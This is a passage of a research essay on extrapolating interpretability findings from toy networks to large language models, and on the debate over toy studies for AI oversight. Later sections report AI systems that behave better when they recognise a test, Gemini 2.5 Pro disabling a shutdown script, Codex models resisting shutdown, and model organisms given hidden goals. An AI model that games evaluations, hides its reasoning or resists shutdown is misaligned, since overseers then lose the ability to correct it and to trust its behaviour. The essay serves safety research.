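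A stricter policy would require evidence that both systems use the same mechanism. Steel calls the problem with this the extrapolator's circle. A researcher who studies rats to learn about a mechanism in humans would have to know the human mechanism already, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Likewise, anyone who defends a toy model by pointing to the same steps in a large model must already have found those steps in the large model.

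Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the whole process in the animal, then compare it with the human process only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. For example, the first stage of aflatoxin metabolism is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second stage, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats, the poison then binds to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation, which also appears in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers did not have to trace the full process in a living person.

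Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sets out the logic with a chain of causes:

$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y.$$

Here $C$ is exposure to aflatoxin, $Y$ is cancer, and the other letters are stages in between. Every effect of $C$ on $Y$ passes through $E$, which makes $E$ a bottleneck. If exposure still changes $E$ in humans, differences between the species at earlier stages do not block the effect.

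### Where to compare two networks

The residual stream at the last position is a bottleneck in a transformer, because everything that affects the next token must pass through it. In the program `K = apple, B = K, print B`, a researcher could replace "apple" with another noun and check whether the activation at that position changes in both a toy and a large model. If it does, the first line affects the answer in both.

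That comparison would not reveal whether the two models use the same algorithm, because near the output the last position holds "apple" however the model found it. Steel's method is designed for claims that one thing affects another. Such claims can hold even if the intermediate steps differ, provided the effect still occurs. A claim about algorithms is about those steps, so researchers have to compare the models at an earlier stage, where different algorithms would produce different contents. The network trained on 17-line programs holds the value itself at intermediate lines, whereas pretrained models that track boxes mostly pass on an address.

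The circle partly remains, since researchers still need to know where differences are likely. Khosrowi notes that aflatoxin researchers knew the mechanism in animals, how its effects varied between species, and which differences in metabolism caused that variation. Even so, one critic doubts that they escaped the circle. For neural networks, researchers know least about which differences cause a mechanism to vary. Li and Webb's experiments on the number of different words in training are among the few that link a change in the data to a change in the mechanism.

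Khosrowi also separates explaining an effect that has already occurred from predicting one that has not. Suppose free bed nets reduce malaria in one region. People in another region might use the nets for fishing, and data collected there before the nets arrive can't show whether they will. Similarly, process tracing can help explain why an existing open model fails on four-line chains, but a model that hasn't been trained yet has no activations to compare. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, for example by trying the nets' insecticide on local mosquitoes. For a future language model, the nearest equivalent is probably to study smaller models trained the same way.

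### A toy replaces three things at once

Besides the internal, external and construct validity described in the first section, König and colleagues use a fourth kind, statistical validity, which is how reliably an estimate from a limited sample reflects the true value. Toy studies can have high statistical validity because researchers can train small networks many times with little compute, but some of Chen and colleagues' results come from single runs. Sampling large models is harder, and Trott asks what would count as a representative sample of language models.

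König and colleagues define the effect of a change in training as

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi],$$

where $\psi$ is the original training recipe, $a$ is the change, $y$ is the outcome, and $\varnothing$ means no change. In Li and Webb's experiments, $\psi$ is the recipe for a small network, $a$ could be training on 500 words instead of 100, and $y$ is how often swapping the activations for two rules switches the answer. To extend the result to a large model, one has to assume that $\tau$ is similar for that model's recipe.

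Researchers can rarely afford the ideal experiment, so they use a cheaper model, a cheaper change in training or an outcome that is cheaper to measure. A cheaper model can stand in well for a large one, although the results may not generalize. One developer accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. But such predictions can fail when the mix of training text changes, and a small model can't be used to study an ability that appears only above a certain size.

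The other two substitutions mainly threaten construct validity. For example, researchers often fine-tune a model on private data to estimate how much it would leak if it had seen the same data in pretraining. Fine-tuning usually repeats the data several times, so this method tends to overestimate the leakage.

Toy recurrence studies make all three substitutions, since they also measure accuracy on chains or swaps instead of the ability that prompted the study. König and colleagues warn that threats to validity accumulate when a study combines several such substitutions.

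### How far one result should move an estimate

The following calculation is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a large model uses some mechanism $M$. If it does, a toy trained on a similar task will learn $M$ with probability 0.9. If it does not, the toy will still learn $M$ with probability 0.75, because $M$ is an easy solution to a clean task. The researcher trains the toy, and it learns $M$. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

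$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.75} = \frac{0.18}{0.78} \approx 0.23.$$

The estimate rises by only three percentage points, even if we understand the toy perfectly, because the toy would probably have learned $M$ anyway. If the second probability were 0.1 instead of 0.75, the same result would raise the estimate to 0.69. With the original numbers, a toy that failed to learn $M$ would be more informative, lowering the estimate to 0.09.

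Researchers often design toy tasks in ways that make a result likely whether or not large models work the same way. Wu, Geiger and Millière, for example, redesigned their programs to rule out shortcuts, which was sensible because they wanted to study chain-following. But the redesign made chain-following likely whatever pretrained models do, so finding it is only weak evidence about those models. A toy model provides better evidence about a large model if its training data resemble the large model's and allow several solutions.

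Training more toy models adds only limited support for a claim about a large model. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016) analyse a similar problem in physics. Black holes should emit a faint radiation that nobody can detect from Earth, so physicists look for its counterpart in laboratory fluids, where sound waves cannot escape from a fast-flowing region. Dardashti and colleagues prove that such an experiment can make the claim about black holes more probable if some uncertain assumption bears on both systems. Each further kind of fluid adds support, but the total levels off.

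The same happens in the toy example. Let the shared assumption $X$ be that predicting the next token tends to favour $M$ in transformers of any size, and give it a probability of 0.5. Suppose the large model uses $M$ with probability 0.35 if $X$ is true and 0.05 if it is false. Suppose a toy model learns $M$ with probability 0.94 if $X$ is true and 0.62 if it is false. These numbers reproduce the 0.2, 0.9 and 0.75 above. The table shows the estimated probability that the large model uses $M$ after several toy models have all learned it.

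| Number of toys | Each toy treated as separate evidence about the large model | Toys informative only about $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

No matter how many toy models learn $M$, they can at most make the researcher certain of $X$, and the probability that the large model uses $M$ would then be only 0.35. Raising that probability further requires evidence about the large model.

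Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, object even to the first step. They argue that linking $X$ to black holes already assumes part of what the experiment is supposed to establish. The fluids can support the claim that anything our theory of black holes describes accurately will emit the radiation, but not that the theory describes real black holes. Similarly, a toy study can support the claim that transformers trained under certain conditions tend to learn $M$, but not that a large model's training meets those conditions. The objection is weaker for open language models, because researchers can look inside them. Outsiders studying a closed model are closer to the physicists' position.

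### Six claims and what they assume

The claims below run roughly from those that need the least information about the large model to those that need the most.

| Claim about the large model | What must hold besides the toy result |
|---|---|
| It could use this mechanism | It has the layers, the precision and the kind of attention that the mechanism needs |
| It is subject to this limit | It meets the assumptions of a proof, or the toy failed for a reason that also applies to it |
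| The hypothesis is worth testing in it | Its training could plausibly produce the mechanism, and some test could count against the hypothesis |
| A tool that was right about the toy will be right about it | The tool did not rely on something peculiar to the toy |
| It uses the same algorithm | The two models agree at stages where rival algorithms would differ |
| It has a safety-relevant property, or lacks it | The task measures that property, and for a claim of absence, no other mechanism could produce it |

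A toy study can show that a mechanism is possible. The economist Thomas Schelling built a model of segregation in which people of two colours live on a grid and move only if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour. The grid soon becomes segregated. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, treat this as a how-possibly explanation. It shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes, but not that it did so in Chicago. Likewise, the network trained on 17-line programs shows one way a transformer can bind variables, but pretrained models may do it differently.

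Reutlinger and colleagues contrast Schelling's model with a model of the Sun and a single planet. Both are unrealistic, but physicists can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and work out how far off the single-planet model is. There is no comparable theory of how a circuit changes when one adds ordinary text and 60 more layers. Reutlinger and colleagues limit their account to mathematical models, so it applies only loosely to trained networks.

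A proof about depth can support a claim about a large model's limits without a comparison of its mechanisms with the toy model's. This fits a suggestion in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) that some extrapolations may not require process tracing. A toy model's failure to learn a task in training is much weaker evidence of a limit, as Gemini 3 Pro's partial success on three-hop questions suggests.

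Toy models can also supply initial hypotheses for later work to revise. Reutlinger and colleagues describe an economic model in which pairs of people pool all their money and split it at random. It reproduces the general shape of real income distributions, and a successor in which people save part of their money fits the data better. The toy models of modular addition similarly supplied an initial hypothesis about Llama, which was right about the use of several angles but wrong about the periods and the circuit.

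Trott suggests starting with mechanisms that work directly on tokens and clearly help predict the next one, as induction heads do. Long chains of assignments are a less promising case because they are probably rare in ordinary text.

The best evidence that a toy model and a large model use the same algorithm is the relay in pointer chains. In both Ouro and small looped transformers trained from scratch, information moves down the program about as far as attention reaches back. The models match at an intermediate stage, where other algorithms would look different. But Ouro shows the long relay only with a LoRA, so the match is evidence only about the modified model.

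Steel warns that an intervention can change the structure it acts on. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village made a second rice crop possible each year, but landowners then hired machines to harvest faster, which lowered the wages of poorer villagers. Knowing how the village economy worked before the project would not have let someone predict how it worked afterwards. A LoRA can likewise make existing heads behave in ways they normally do not.

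### Tools tested on a known answer

Safety researchers often fine-tune a language model to have a known quirk, then test whether their tools can find the quirk. These models, called model organisms, are closer to ordinary language models than toy models are because they start from a pretrained model, but they can still make a tool look better than it is.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, such as ones about baking cakes, while others gave risky financial advice or hid a secret word. The researchers compared each model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the first five tokens of random, unrelated web text. They then scaled up the average difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered unrelated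 questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. With the difference added, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist mentioned "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers also gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

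The tool recovered an answer the researchers already knew, but they suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a theme shared by all the fine-tuning examples. When they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, the traces mostly disappeared. The tool might therefore miss the same quirk in a model that had picked it up during broad training.

Training a toy recurrence model is an extreme case of narrow training, since every example follows the rule under study. A probe that easily reads the rule from the model's activations may be relying on a signal that would be much fainter in a model with thousands of other things to represent. One could check this by mixing the synthetic task into ordinary text in smaller and smaller amounts and recording when the probe stops working. But the network might stop learning the mechanism before the signal becomes too faint for the probe,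 as Exoo and colleagues' network did when sums of two variables were too rare. Mixing in other data also made some of the model organisms worse at learning their quirk.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) analysed hundreds of small models trained on tasks such as matching parentheses, to see whether their internals predict how they handle unfamiliar inputs. It cautions that similar analyses may be difficult in larger models, where the roles of individual attention heads are less isolated and random differences between training runs matter less.

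### What following a chain stands for

Even a perfect match between a toy model and a large one would apply only to the task researchers gave them. Safety researchers, however, want to understand abilities such as planning, or reasoning that a model conceals.

Planning means choosing between actions by comparing where they lead. In a chain such as D = B, B = K, K = apple, each variable has only one value, so there is nothing to choose. Tracking swaps comes closer, because a planner has to work out what a series of actions would do, but the task supplies the actions. Cheng and Zhang's task, deciding which of two nodes can be reached from a starting point, requires exploring some alternatives, but it has no goal that makes one route better than another. A high score on any of these tasks is evidence of a skill that planning may need, but a planner would need others too.

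Concealed reasoning is even further from what the task measures. A model conceals its reasoning if it reaches a conclusion through steps it does not write down and what it does write gives a different impression. In the pointer tasks, the model must answer immediately, so it writes no reasoning that could mislead anyone. The tasks measure how much a model can compute without writing down the steps. A model that can follow only two lines might still conceal a single thought, such as that it is probably being tested, while a model that can follow 50 lines might never conceal anything.

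A stand-in for the outcome can also fail for the models that matter most. König and colleagues cite evidence that a common shortcut, estimating a benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark, fails for the best models. Researchers could test chain-following as a stand-in for planning by checking whether models with a longer reach also plan better, or by applying a LoRA that lengthens reach and testing the altered model on planning problems. Jin and colleagues trained new LoRAs for their questions in ordinary language, so those results do not show whether chain-following is a good stand-in.

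Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability need the most support. One clear demonstration proves that a model has an ability, but a claim that it lacks one has to rule out every mechanism that might produce it, including those that a small change would switch on. Someone who tested only the unmodified Qwen3-8B might have concluded that it can't follow long chains, but it followed them once Jin and colleagues added their small LoRA.

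## The dispute over the value of toy studies for safety

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and overseers can read it for signs of deception or sabotage. If more of the reasoning moves into the activations, overseers will need other ways to follow it. Safety researchers disagree about whether studying small networks will help them find those ways or whether they should study current models instead.

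### What overseers could lose

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) lists three stages at which written reasoning is useful: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to map how this work could become harder. A replacement for written reasoning would face different demands at each stage. Before a release, researchers might spend months studying the circuits behind one suspicious behaviour, but a monitor has to keep up with every conversation.

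For now, the design of transformers gives some protection, because a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this limit as opaque serial depth. They point out that, if widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits cannot solve some planning problems in which each action's outcome is partly random. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning before it writes anything.

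An upper bound on depth rules out a computation only if we know how much depth that computation needs. Unless we know this for a plan to deceive an overseer, a bound like those for the Gemma 3 models does not show that the plan would have to appear in the text. Recurrence tasks instead measure how many dependent steps a model completes without writing. But a safety argument based on the number it completes by default could fail after a little more training, as the LoRA in Qwen3-8B showed.

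The text must also reflect the reasoning. To judge whether it does, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and actively searching for questions the reader gets wrong. They also suggest examining what training rewarded. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people probably remains readable, whereas rewards for solving hard problems can also reinforce any text that helps solve them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think pretraining still shapes the text more than those rewards do, but that this could change if developers greatly expand reasoning training.

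*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* makes an exception to its main argument for harmful acts that require step-by-step work. Written reasoning is most useful to a monitor in these cases, because the model cannot decide first and write a justification afterwards. The paper also cites signs that monitors could sometimes use activations instead. In one study, probes still recovered an accurate description of the situation when the model's output was biased or manipulated. In another, probes predicted whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing the relevant reasoning. Neither probe result shows whether the model uses the information.

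### Small networks first

Large language models can easily do the tasks in ARC's AlgZoo collection. ARC therefore argues that anyone who hopes to explain such a model completely should first be able to explain a tiny network that does only one of these tasks. ARC thinks researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partially understanding enormous ones. Even failing to explain the small networks would be useful, because it would show how hard the larger problem is.

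One safety use ARC has in mind is estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. An estimate derived from the weights would not require observing the event. ARC wants an algorithm to produce such estimates, so no person would need to follow the reasoning. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

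Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to understand the whole network. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives a personal view rather than the company's, Gao compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading, whereas a proper debugger exposes wrong assumptions all at once. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be scheming (pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own).

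Gao's other reason is that future systems will probably look very different from today's. Researchers who know why a safety method works can tell which changes are likely to break it, so they are less likely to discover a failure too late than if they knew only that it works.

Gao cites as a sign of progress the models that OpenAI researchers trained from scratch to have sparse circuits. In 2022, researchers explained indirect object identification with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the earlier researchers had to work with an existing model. Gao does not expect the sparse method itself to reach frontier models, but hopes that an interpretable version of GPT-1,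 the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, would reveal recurring patterns that help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

*Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, an earlier argument for studying small circuits, supports turning to methods that scale if researchers have understood many small circuits and the work is neither getting easier nor teaching them anything general. Results since then have been mixed. Sparse training has made some circuits much easier to read, but ARC stopped being able to understand the models it studied somewhere between 32 and 432 parameters.

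### Small networks as laboratory instruments

Some researchers make a more modest case for toy models. They argue that a small network trained on a known rule is useful for learning what a good explanation looks like, whether or not it resembles a large model. Gregor Mendel similarly studied peas because their traits were easy to isolate and count, and he found a regularity that was hard to see elsewhere. With a small network, researchers can trace the computation, retrain the network to see whether the same mechanism returns, and find out which plausible explanations are wrong. Later experiments would have to test which principles also hold in large models.

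The recurrence studies partly support this defence. For example, Li and colleagues' comparison of candidate algorithms for rearrangements would have been much harder to set up for an unknown algorithm in a large model.

But being a good laboratory does not by itself make a toy task worth studying for safety. The same defence would apply to any small system that researchers can fully control, however little it helped an overseer. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* takes an intermediate position. It compares lacking theories of how models work to doing structural engineering without models of wind shear. But it also urges researchers to analyse problems that matter rather than illustrate their methods on toys in the hope that someone else will apply them.

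### Testing ideas on current models

Neel Nanda led the 2023 study that showed how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, one of the most complete explanations of a trained network. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious hopes for interpretability were probably dead. That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Nanda's team had given up on complete reverse-engineering. Nanda made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

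Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being evaluated. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. The field had spent years on sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into simpler features, but this direction worked better. The researchers got this result while understanding little of how the model worked as a whole.

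If the direction also represented concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda's team raise this possibility themselves but do not think it happened.

The team recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety, then a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. They advise trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the written reasoning. Open-ended exploration should, in their view, begin in a setting that resembles future systems, and they aim to check after about two weeks whether it has led anywhere. They exclude toy models, tiny language models and purpose-built model organisms from these settings because the quirks of such models may not carry over. They still think great projects on these models are possible, but ask for a more convincing link to a safety goal.

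One commenter objected that this way of choosing projects would have discouraged Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Nanda's team accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expect that too many will do so anyway because they enjoy it.

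### Doubts about explaining models by their parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) question the whole approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They note that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation also leaves out exceptions, where many of the dangers are.

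They would start at a higher level, with patterns of activity across many neurons. Their preferred method, representation engineering, finds such patterns for properties like honesty and strengthens or weakens them. They report that it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. Anthropic's researchers used much the same kind of tool when they subtracted the direction from Claude, so these critics and Nanda's team differ less in practice than their titles suggest.

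The argument about compression is too strong, because overseers often need to explain one behaviour rather than the entire model. In Llama, for example, 28 neurons did much of one layer's addition, but those neurons alone did not preserve the model's full accuracy.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that studying single parts teaches us little. Chains of dependent steps seem easier to disrupt, since blocking one kind of attention in the middle layers was enough to stop Jin and colleagues' modified Qwen3-8B from following them. A model's overall behaviour may therefore be spread across many parts even if a particular serial computation is not.

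Another objection, specific to toy models, is that researchers choose tasks they can already solve, so they have a good idea of which algorithms to look for. Developers use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, where finding the right hypothesis is the hard part. Yet even in toy models, such as Chen and colleagues' one-layer networks, knowing the task has not always been enough for researchers to find the mechanism. The objection is right that researchers would have far less to start from when studying a dangerous behaviour in a frontier model.

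### Whether small and large models follow the same rules

There is better evidence that toy and large models share principles than that they share parts. For example, toy models and Llama both represent numbers as several angles, but they use those angles in different circuits.

Nanda's team suggest that this may be because a network has some legible structure that drives most of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded mainly with the legible structure. If they are right, researchers may learn more from toy models about that structure than about the tail, since ordinary text contains far more exceptions than a synthetic task. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the danger to lie in the tail.

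Toy networks also learn messy rules, such as the first-line rule in the network trained on variable programs. Studying these networks can show how such a rule persists after the network learns a better solution, but cannot identify which rules a model trained on the internet has learned.

Gao's programme avoids part of this problem. A sparse GPT-1 would be small, but it would learn from ordinary text, so its mechanisms could reflect the same kind of data as a large model's. However, researchers would lose some of the control that makes recurrence tasks attractive, because they would not know the correct algorithm in advance.

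Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study in which Google DeepMind researchers worked for months to find the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that carried out one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts explained the model's performance less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott take this as a sign that the approach will not scale, but ARC could equally read it as a result of attempting large models too early. Because the study fits both readings, a better test would be whether methods improved on small networks save researchers time, or explain more variants of a task, on a model the size of Chinchilla.

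### How much understanding is enough

The Claude audit shows that partial understanding can be enough to reveal a problem. The audit would have been less informative if the rate of misbehaviour had stayed at 0% after the researchers subtracted the direction, because they could not have told whether the model was behaving well or still recognising the tests in some other way. Partial understanding is therefore most useful for finding or changing a behaviour that researchers can then observe. Ensuring that a model has no hidden aim requires much more.

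Gao's case is strongest here, but it may require something impossible. One commenter on Gao's post argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Even a perfect answer to one question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. In practice, when a researcher removes one part of a model, other parts also compensate. If Gao settled for answers that are only more reliable than today's, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious. The commenter still wanted the work to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

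ARC's algorithm would avoid the limit on human memory, but it would still have to handle the detail, which ARC has not yet managed even in a tiny network.

Another commenter on Gao's post saw a risk in relying on partial signals. If developers select models that trigger fewer alarms, they may get models that evade the alarms instead of behaving well. A full explanation might be harder to evade because it would show what had changed. This is plausible, but the recurrence studies provide no evidence for it because none of their networks were rewarded for hiding their computation from a probe.

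### Whether tools that work on toys deserve trust

Nanda's team distinguишes research that improves methods from research that explains a particular phenomenon. They think explanations of phenomena in models far from future systems are mostly of little direct use, but that studying such models can show which methods work. This is a reasonable role for toy recurrence models, though success on them can be misleadingly easy. Yudin's steering, for example, worked more reliably in a small network than in Llama.

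Failures are often more informative than successes. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision. When researchers set layers of the model to random values, the maps from one popular method barely changed, so those maps could not have shown what the model had learned. A tool that fails such a simple check doesn't need an expensive trial on a frontier model, and passing only justifies a harder test.

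Studying large models can reveal faults that studying small ones would not. In the language model BERT, the sentences that most activated one neuron seemed to share a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when researchers used a different collection of text. A synthetic dataset with one kind of sentence would not have shown this. In a similar case, Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, without learning whether this made them useful. The team had expected probes built on the resulting features to work better on unfamiliar data, but tests showed this was mostly false.

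Gao replies that ambitious work has good measures too, such as whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these measures. That leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but also means no current explanation of a network meets the standard that Gao's argument for full understanding relies on.

One compromise is to give a large model a task with a known answer, as Brauer and colleagues did when they applied the logit lens to chained equations in DeepSeek V3. This tests the tool at scale while keeping the main advantage of a toy task.

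### What the same effort could achieve elsewhere

Nanda's team also describe an investigation that needed no access to activations. While solving mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so months of circuit analysis would have been a poor use of time. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite such an instruction.

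However, this method worked because the model wrote down what it was considering, so it offers little guidance for a model that reasons in vectors. Nanda's team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but was too uncertain about what those models would look like to study the problem productively. When the available stand-ins are this limited, the team usually prefers to wait for more capable models.

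Small latent-reasoning and looped models are most useful while researchers wait for developers to adopt similar designs. Methods like Cheng and Zhang's interventions on internal vectors might be ready by then, or they might not fit the designs that developers choose, in which case the work would have been misdirected. If GPT-6 Astra is indeed a looped transformer, the case for waiting has weakened since December 2025. Nanda's team would probably then prefer to study that model directly, but outsiders cannot inspect its activations, so small or open looped models may be the best they have.

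*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to Nanda's team, warns that their standard will displace research aimed at understanding models. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and researchers who do it must still outperform methods that don't. The reply expects only projects that improve a score to survive. Its example is tools that put activations into words. A reader can't trace which part of the activation led to the description, and the tool can falsely report the thoughts a monitor is supposed to detect.

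The original proposal is less strict than this suggests. A project about understanding can meet it by making a falsifiable prediction, even one with no obvious connection to safety. Chen and colleagues' tests on random numbers would count, although Nanda's team would still ask how understanding number sequences helps with a safety goal. The reply argues that the pressure to beat simple methods drives out good research, but this is an empirical question, and the reply doesn't count abandoned projects.

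The trade-off also depends on where a researcher works. Training a two-layer network many times takes little money and no access to a company's models, so a student can do experiments on toy models that would be impossible on Claude. A researcher at a frontier laboratory who takes on the same project neglects models that few others can examine. Nanda's team believe their advice also applies outside companies, since simple methods often need less computing power. But mostly insiders have the advantage the team describe of being among the first to study a new model's internals.

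### From known values to hidden aims

Comparing toy and pretrained models has given overseers some idea of what to look for, since a monitor that searches for a value would miss it if the model passes on only the value's address. But toy recurrence studies have not produced a method for detecting a hidden aim in a deployed model.

The closest experiments use model organisms. Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to identify it. Nanda's team think the experiment was valuable but imperfect. The investigators had access to training data that included obviously suspicious documents, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A developer whose model had learned a goal from ordinary training might have no such documents to search for.

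Recurrence tasks are even easier, because the researcher knows every correct intermediate value. Even when Brauer and colleagues used a second language model to decode the dots, they were looking for the steps of a calculation. But an aim might affect only a few decisions, and nobody would have a list of its steps.

A blind test could combine the two lines of work. One team would train several models that reason in vectors, and give some of them an aim that influences only certain answers. They would mix the examples that teach the aim into a large amount of ordinary training data, to avoid the obvious traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. A second team, without access to the training data, would have to identify which models had an aim and which answers it had affected. Including models without an aim is essential, because otherwise a detector that flags every model would get a perfect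 score.
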